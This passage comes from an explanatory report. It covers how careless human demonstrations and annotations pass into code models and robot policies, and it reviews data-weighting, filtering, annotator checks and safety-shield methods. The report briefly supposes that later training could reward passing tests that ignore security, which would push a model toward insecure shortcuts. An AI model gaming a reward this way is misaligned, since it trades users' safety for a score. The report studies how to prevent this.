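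Later tests used harder tasks and newer models, and insecure code remained common. Veracode, a software security company, gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks for its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) and found security flaws in 45% of the resulting code. In *BaxBench* (2025), Vero, Mündler and colleagues gave models 392 tasks that involved building the server side of web applications, and successfully attacked about half of the programs that worked.

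*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 200 tasks from real projects in which human programmers had introduced a vulnerability while adding the same feature. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 10.5%, so about five in six of its working solutions were insecure. The agent may have picked up these mistakes from human code, or the dangers in these tasks may simply be hard to notice.

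All of these tests predate the leading models of late 2026, so their percentages may not describe current assistants.

### Matching a model's bugs to human bugs

A more direct method is to take a vulnerability that a programmer introduced and later fixed, show the model the code leading up to it, and see which version the model writes. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) did this in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* Copilot reproduced the vulnerable version about 33% of the time, the fixed version about 25% of the time, and wrote something else in the remaining cases. It was more likely to write vulnerable code when the original vulnerability was older.

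Two later studies looked at ordinary bugs. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) found that Codex, the model behind Copilot, produced known one-line bugs up to twice as often as their known corrections. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on a well-known collection of Java bugs and found that, on average, 44% of the models' errors were identical to the original human bug.

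Reproducing a programmer's bug exactly is much better evidence of copying than making a similar kind of mistake, since there are many ways to get a line wrong. It isn't conclusive, though, because short lines leave little room for variety, and a model might make an obvious mistake for the same reason the programmer did. The companies behind many of these models also don't publish their training data, so researchers usually assume a bug was in it if the code was public.

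Testing the models on bugs that programmers made after training ended would help show whether the models had memorized older bugs. If a model reproduced old bugs far more often than equally difficult new ones, it would probably have memorized the old ones. If it reproduced both equally often, it might have learned a general habit, or the mistakes might just be easy to make.

### Records that would separate the causes

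Several causes can produce the same unsafe act, and each would leave different evidence in a developer's records.

| Possible cause | Driving example | Coding example | Useful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied habit | Most recorded drivers roll through stop signs | Most similar programs paste in user input | The training examples for that situation and the share that are unsafe |
| Design choice | A mode that permits higher speeds | Instructions that favor short code | Settings, written rules and the date of each change |
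| Missing context | The cameras can't show which lane a signal controls | The request doesn't mention that strangers will use the program | Everything the model received as input |
| Later training | A reward for finishing trips quickly | A reward for passing tests that ignore security | Copies of the model from before and after each stage |
| Rare situation | An unusual intersection | A little-used programming library | The number of similar training examples |

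These causes can combine. A network might learn from human drivers to roll through stop signs, then do it more often because later training rewarded shorter trips. Testing copies of the model saved at each stage would show when the habit appeared and when it grew.

The most convincing test would be to retrain the model with the unsafe examples replaced by safe ones and everything else unchanged. The robot experiments with deliberately flawed demonstrations worked this way, as did the fine-tuning of GPT-4o on insecure code. Fully retraining a commercial model would be very expensive, but a developer could run the test on a smaller one.

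Even that test would show only that the habit came from people, not that those people were careless. A code project's history might show whether the author was writing a classroom exercise or rushing to release a product. A driving recording might show whether someone rolled through a stop sign after checking every direction or while looking at a phone. Tesla's graders saw such clips, and their grades would show whether they missed the rolling stops or considered them good driving.

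## Scoring people and cleaning their data

Developers can score training examples or the people who produce them, then remove or correct whatever scores badly. This often makes the trained system more successful, but whether it also makes the system safer depends on what the score measures. A shortcut can score highly on success, speed or consistency if it works and everyone takes it the same way. Few published methods measure safety, though the damage filter in OopsieVerse does.

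### Weighting demonstrators by expertise

Many methods for robots give each recorded action a weight $w$. Training then minimizes

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{(o,a)\in D} w(o,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o)$$

Ordinary behavior cloning gives every demonstrated action a weight of 1, and removing an episode sets the weights of its actions to 0. Sagheb and Losey's *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* compares earlier methods using a more general version of this weighting formula. ILEED sets the weight to the demonstrator's estimated expertise in the current situation. BCND sets it to the probability that the previous round's policy gave to the action, which pulls training toward whatever people did most often.

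ILEED learns a policy and estimates each demonstrator's expertise at the same time, without labels identifying the experts. It assumes that experts act more consistently than novices in a given situation.

A simplified example with three operators shows how this can go wrong. Ana and Ben are careful and pass the wineglass on whichever side has more room. Cal is hurried and always pushes straight in. The learner assumes that one of the three actions (passing left, passing right or pushing straight in) is right, and that an operator with expertise $e$ takes it with probability $e$ and otherwise picks one of the three at random.

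| Operator | Passes left | Passes right | Pushes straight in | Estimated expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cal | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

For each action, the learner finds the expertise levels that would best explain the records if that action were correct. If pushing is correct, Cal is a perfect expert and the other two choose at random, which gives the 30 recorded choices a probability of $(1/3)^{20}$. If passing left is correct, the best estimates are 0.4 for Ana, 0.1 for Ben and 0 for Cal, and the same choices are about 12,000 times less likely than if pushing is correct. They are equally unlikely if passing right is correct. The learner therefore copies Cal and ignores both careful operators.

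The ranking would flip if Ana and Ben had both passed on the same side at least nine times in ten. It could also flip if the learner accounted for which side had more room, because Ana and Ben's choices would then be predictable. Consistency is most misleading when the recording leaves out the reason for a careful choice.

Other general quality measures have similar problems. A smoothness score like the one Siemens uses can favor a shove over a detour. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that selecting demonstrations by such measures sometimes gave a worse policy than selecting them at random.

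### Ranking episodes by their effect on the policy

CUPID scores a demonstration by its effect on what the trained policy does. The developer trains a policy on all the data, runs it a number of times, and marks each run $+1$ for success or $-1$ for failure. The software then estimates, without retraining, how much more likely the actions in each run would become if a given episode counted slightly more in training. Leaving out a constant, the score of episode $\xi$ over $m$ test runs is

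$$\text{influence}(\xi)\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}R(\tau_i)\,I(\tau_i,\xi)$$

where $R(\tau_i)$ is the mark for run $\tau_i$ and $I(\tau_i,\xi)$ is the estimated change in the log-probability of its actions.

Suppose the policy makes ten test runs at the shelf. In four it shoves the box in and breaks the glass. In the other six it goes around the glass, and five of those runs reach the shelf. Giving a hurried episode more weight raises the log-probability of each shoving run by 0.3 and lowers that of each careful run by 0.2. If only the box's position matters, the hurried episode scores

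$$\frac{4(0.3)+5(-0.2)-1(-0.2)}{10}=+0.04$$

and the developer keeps it as helpful. If a broken glass counts as failure, the score is

$$\frac{-4(0.3)+5(-0.2)-1(-0.2)}{10}=-0.20$$

and the same episode becomes a candidate for removal.

Agia and colleagues marked only success and failure. On the robomimic benchmark, they trained state-of-the-art diffusion policies with less than a third of the data, chosen this way, and they saw similar gains on real robots. All the demonstrations in their setup completed the task, so the method can identify harmful examples that filtering for success would miss.

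This method would be among the easiest to adapt to safety of the robot methods that rank or filter data by success, because the developer only has to change how the test runs are marked. But a person or an automated system must detect the damage during those runs, and an unsafe policy has to run either in a good simulator or among objects the developer is willing to break.

### Removing moments without progress

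Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SCIZOR*, score individual moments instead of whole episodes. They train a model to look at the start and end of a two-second segment and estimate how many seconds of normal progress lie between them. The segment's score is

$$V=T-T_p$$

where $T$ is the time that actually passed and $T_p$ is the predicted progress. A high score means that the robot is behind schedule.

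If an operator stops for two seconds to check what is behind the glass, the two images look almost the same. The model might predict 0.25 seconds of progress, for a score of 1.75. If a hurried operator does in two seconds what usually takes four, the score is $-2$. The paper lists collisions among the errors worth removing, but a collision that doesn't delay the task may not raise the score.

Slow operators face a further penalty. Each moment's final score is the mean of its own score and its episode's average, because people who are skilled or error-prone tend to be so throughout. The software removes moments with final scores above 0.58. A moment that scores 0.7 by itself gets a final score of 0.40 in a quick operator's episode with an average of 0.1, so it stays. In a slow, careful operator's episode with an average of 0.6, the same moment gets 0.65 and the software removes it.

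A second filter removes segments that nearly duplicate others in both images and actions. This could help when many people take the same shortcut, such as a similar shove, because their segments would be near-duplicates. It could equally remove some of the repeated careful motions, so the benefit is uncertain.

Together, the filters raised success rates by an average of 15.4% across several benchmarks, including one built from more than a million real-robot recordings. The progress filter mostly removed slow motion, failed manipulation and pauses. Zhang and colleagues did not measure damage, so we can't tell from their results whether any of the slow motion they removed was meant to prevent it.

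### Checking annotators with repeated and hidden questions

A company can check annotators' work by having an expert relabel some of it, asking the same question twice, or hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Two 2025 papers by overlapping teams analyze these checks. Both assume that annotators choose how much effort to spend, knowing that the company can't see their choice.

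Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe effort by a number $\eta$, the share of questions the annotator considers carefully. On the rest, the annotator flips a coin. The chance of agreeing with an expert's label is

$$\frac{1+c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ measures how strongly annotators and the expert favor the same answers. It is small when the choices are close. If careful annotators and the expert each prefer the same answer 70% of the time, $c=4\times0.2\times0.2=0.16$. An annotator who is always careful then agrees with the expert on 58% of questions, and one who is careful 80% of the time agrees on 56.4%. The expert would have to label nearly 4,000 questions before that difference was twice its standard error.

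Real data can be easier than this, but not always by enough. On three of four datasets, even an ideal test, run with knowledge of how many people would prefer each answer, needed 100 to 500 labels per annotator. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, experts would have to redo a large part of that work.

Asking the same question twice is more efficient. The chance of getting the same answer both times is

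$$\frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

where $\delta$ allows for careful people who change their minds. If $\delta=0.1$, the always-careful annotator repeats an answer 95% of the time and the other one 86%. About 60 repeated questions are enough to tell them apart by the same standard.

However, the formula describes a careless annotator who guesses. One who always picks the longer answer would score 100%, higher than the careful annotator.

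Scoring annotators by how often they agree with one another can be even worse. Suppose two annotators always pick the longer answer and a third always picks the safe one, and the longer answer is unsafe in half the pairs. The first two agree with each other on every pair and with the third on half of them, so each averages 75% agreement, while the careful annotator averages 50%. A company that dismissed the annotator with the lowest agreement would lose the only one who reads the answers. Hiring more people who take the same shortcut would widen the gap.

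Hidden questions can expose a shortcut that annotators share, because the right answers come from outside the group. This works only if the shortcut gives the wrong answer to some of those questions.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a hidden question should have a nearly certain answer and look like all the others. They find such questions by choosing the pairs about which a reward model is most confident. But a reward model that learned to favor length will tend to be most confident when the better answer is also longer, and someone who skims will get those questions right. The researchers suggest having experts screen the final selection, which would give the company a chance to notice the pattern.

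In a test of hidden questions, 90 people chose the safer of two answers to each of nine prompts. Two of the nine were checks. Half the participants got checks that looked like ordinary questions, and the other half got checks that contained an instruction such as "Please select Response 1."

| Type of check | Accuracy on other questions, passed both checks | Accuracy on other questions, failed at least one |
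|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Visible instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking checks separated the two groups better, by 11 points instead of 7, but that difference is small for an experiment of this size. Someone who guessed would pass both checks a quarter of the time. People who failed still got most of the other questions right, so discarding all their work would remove about four correct labels for every wrong one.

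Unlike most of the robot studies, this experiment scored people on safety judgments. But the other seven questions had fairly clear answers too, so passing the checks may not predict whether someone would notice one dangerous step in a long answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues did not train a model on the labels.

### Paying for effort

Checks can also change how people work if their pay depends on the result. In both papers' models, the annotator weighs the expected payment against the cost of the effort. Suppose a batch contains two hidden questions and pays a bonus for getting both right. Someone who considers a share $\eta$ of questions carefully and guesses the rest passes with probability $\left(\frac{1+\eta}{2}\right)^2$. If full effort costs this person the equivalent of 50 cents and the cost rises with the square of $\eta$, a bonus of $B$ dollars gives a net benefit of

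$$B\left(\frac{1+\eta}{2}\right)^2-0.5\,\eta^2$$

With a 50-cent bonus, the annotator's best choice is $\eta=1/3$, which means guessing on two-thirds of the questions. With a $1 bonus, the best choice is $\eta=1$, which means guessing on none. A small bonus can therefore leave a company with mostly careless work even though every annotator responds to it sensibly.

More checks help, but more slowly than they would if annotators chose their effort without regard to the test. In that case, a long test would separate good work from bad almost perfectly. But annotators who know that a long test measures effort accurately can lower their effort until they are only just above the passing mark. The company's shortfall from not being able to observe effort directly shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ with $n$ checks and an all-or-nothing bonus, and in proportion to $1/n$ if pay rises steadily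 with measured quality. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall by a factor of about 2.3 with the bonus and 4 with steadily rising pay.

These results are about ideal annotators. Liu, Cai and colleagues offered everyone a bonus for passing the checks, so their experiment shows how well the checks identify accurate people, not whether the bonus made anyone more careful. In the earlier experiment with suggested emissions figures, a bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference.

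Incentives also work only on what the checks measure. If the hidden questions never include a long, polished and dangerous answer, a larger bonus gives annotators no reason to look for one.

### Correcting demonstrations instead of discarding them

Sagheb and Losey's method, Counter-BC, keeps every demonstration but lets the policy deviate slightly from the recorded actions. It treats any action within a distance $\Delta$ of the recorded one as something the person might have meant. Training then favors a policy that consistently chooses a single action in each situation, provided that action is within $\Delta$ of the recorded one. A larger $\Delta$ produces simpler, more regular behavior, but if $\Delta$ is too large, the policy loses details the person intended.

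Suppose people mean to carry the box past the glass at a distance of 8 centimeters, but actually carry it anywhere from 4 to 12 centimeters away. If $\Delta$ is 4 centimeters, a path at 8 is within $\Delta$ of every demonstration, so the policy can learn it. Now suppose hurried people all pass at 3 to 5 centimeters because that is quicker. Any path between 1 and 7 centimeters then fits the demonstrations equally well. If the box needs 5 centimeters of clearance, most of those paths hit the glass.

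Sagheb and Losey tested Counter-BC with 20 students, who each used a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey for two minutes. The students sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-center. Over 50 rounds of training per method, robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often than those trained with ordinary behavior cloning, BCND or a simplified version of ILEED. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison put ILEED at a disadvantage, because the simplified version had no information about which person had recorded which actions.

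The hockey test measured hits and efficiency. One simulated task, in which two cars crossed an intersection, involved avoiding collisions, but the researchers scored it by total reward, not by a separate collision rate. They also state that Counter-BC suits people who all intend the same thing. It can correct a careful operator's unsteady hand, but it is not suited to a group that mixes careful operators with ones who mean to push straight in.

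*MIND MELD*, by Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, corrects for each person's habits separately. In their simulator, a car drove itself while a person turned a steering wheel to show what it should have done. Each person first did this for a set of recorded drives for which the researchers had calculated the correct steering. By comparing the person's steering with the correct steering, the system learned whether the person tended to turn too far or not far enough, and too early or too late. If someone usually turns 20% too far, for example, the system can change a recorded turn of 120 degrees to 100.

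After learning from 76 people, the system improved the steering corrections of 42 others by 37.6%. Cars trained on the improved corrections reached their goal 2.1 times as often as those trained on the originals. Each attempt ended when the car reached the goal or crashed, so success required avoiding a crash, which makes this success rate more relevant to safety than most.

The method depends on people making the same errors in the real task as in the calibration. Schrum and colleagues assumed that each person's style would stay constant during the study, but they expect it to change over longer periods. If an operator is careful during a morning calibration but rushes in the afternoon, the method would apply the wrong correction. Repeating the calibration during the shift could help, especially if it looked like ordinary work, as hidden questions do for annotators.

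### Unsafe examples with the right label

Bad examples can make a robot safer if they are labeled as bad in the training data. In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use them to teach a robot its limits. Their system, SECURE, learns from ordinary demonstrations of the task and from examples of situations that people consider too close to danger. To provide these examples without getting hurt, a person can move an arm near a stationary robot or tilt the cup it is holding.

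From the two sets, the system learns a function $h$ that is positive in safe situations and negative in nearly dangerous ones. While the robot works, the software allows an action only if

$$\frac{h_{\text{next}}-h_{\text{now}}}{\Delta t}+\alpha(h_{\text{now}})\ge 0$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function that equals zero at zero. As with Guler and colleagues' software, the robot must slow down as it nears a limit, but SECURE learns the limit from people instead of measuring a distance.

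In a simulated task, a robot had to push a tall block without toppling it. The researchers deliberately recorded bad pushes, some too high, some too fast and some both, and labeled them dangerous. The table compares SECURE with a standard method that learned from the same task demonstrations but had no safety limits.

| Task | Success, standard method | Success, SECURE | Danger rate, standard method | Danger rate, SECURE |
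|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive among 16 moving cars (simulated) | 47% | 49% | 75% | 4% |
| Push a tall block (simulated) | 53% | 97% | 31% | 0% |
| Cut food beside a person's arm (real) | 80% | 90% | 100% | 0% |

These results are some of the clearest evidence that success and safety need separate scores. In the driving task, comparing only the success rates would have missed nearly all of the improvement. In the cutting task, the standard method finished eight of ten attempts but endangered the arm in all ten.

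SECURE has an important weakness with careless demonstrators because it treats every situation in the ordinary demonstrations as safe. If hurried operators regularly brush past the glass, the system learns that brushing past is acceptable. Yang and colleagues report that SECURE still worked well when they flipped up to half of the safe and unsafe labels. That result is hard to interpret, since labels flipped at random half the time carry no information. Random flips also differ from a shared habit, which would mislabel the same situations repeatedly.

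The system lets the people who will be near the robot choose its limits, so an operator's tolerance for risk need not determine them. In a trial with 12 people, one participant said a robot using their own limits behaved exactly as they had defined their comfort zone. With limits learned from the whole group, one person felt the robot was aiming a coffee cup at their face, and another found it too cautious. The trial was too small to establish that personal limits work better.

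Unfinished demonstrations can also be useful if something else scores each step. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Van and colleagues (2026) had an operator guide a simulated arm past an obstacle but stop short of the goal. The simulator scored each step on progress and on whether the arm got too close to obstacles. The robot then learned by trial and error, using the demonstrations in different ways.

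| Use of the unfinished demonstrations | Success after training | Training attempts with contact, out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 422 |
| Robot copies them directly | 0–17% | 1,303–1,375 |
| Separate policy copies them and offers suggestions | 83–100% | 246–319 |

The separate policy influenced the robot only through its estimates of how well things were likely to go, so the robot could do better than the demonstrator. The unfinished demonstrations did not raise the final success rate, which was already 100% without them, but they may have reduced contact during training, which would matter for a robot learning in the real world.

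The pattern did not hold when the obstacle was a tall box and a program generated unfinished demonstrations. In that case, direct copying succeeded 100% of the time and the separate policy 33%. Direct copying also led to 133 training attempts with contact, compared with 990 for the separate policy. So scoring each step can make flawed demonstrations useful, but the best way to use them seems to depend on the task.

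### The costs of strict filtering

The most obvious drawback is the effort required. Sun and colleagues also collected demonstrations that did reach the goal, accepting an attempt only if it touched nothing and took no more than five seconds. The operator, who had used virtual reality occasionally, needed 230 attempts over 35 minutes to produce 10 acceptable ones. With a looser goal, producing 10 took 77 attempts over 10 minutes. The operator rated the effort for the stricter set at 90 out of 100.

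The 10 complete demonstrations amount to about 43 seconds of footage. At that rate, a worker who had to submit three hours of usable footage a day, like the one in Shanxi, would need about 145 hours to record one day's quota. Household chores are easier to record than this task, and the figures come from one person in one session. But daily quotas already put pressure on workers to choose easy motions, and a strict rule would add to it.

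Strict rules can also select for speed. The accepted complete attempts lasted between 3.9 seconds and the 5-second limit. A more cautious person who needed six seconds would have had every attempt rejected, however safe the motion was.

Filtering also removes variety. If a developer drops Ana and Ben from the earlier example for their low expertise scores, the training set loses every example of going around the glass. The same can happen with annotation. In Ghafouri and colleagues' simulation, removing the less consistent half of the annotators changed many of the group's verdicts about harm.

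Recoveries are especially easy to lose when filtering data. A rule that rejects any attempt involving contact leaves no example of what to do after a light touch. SCIZOR should do better because it removes individual moments, so it can delete a failed grasp and keep the second try. But each moment's score includes a fading share of the scores before it, so the start of a recovery is partly penalized for the mistake. A developer who wants the robot to recover well may need to label recoveries and exempt them from the filter.

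Testing whether a filter favors haste would take fairly little work. A skilled operator could record the same task carefully and then in a hurry, and the developer could see which recordings the filter keeps. The DexDICE data already have this form, with aggressive and conservative runs by one person.
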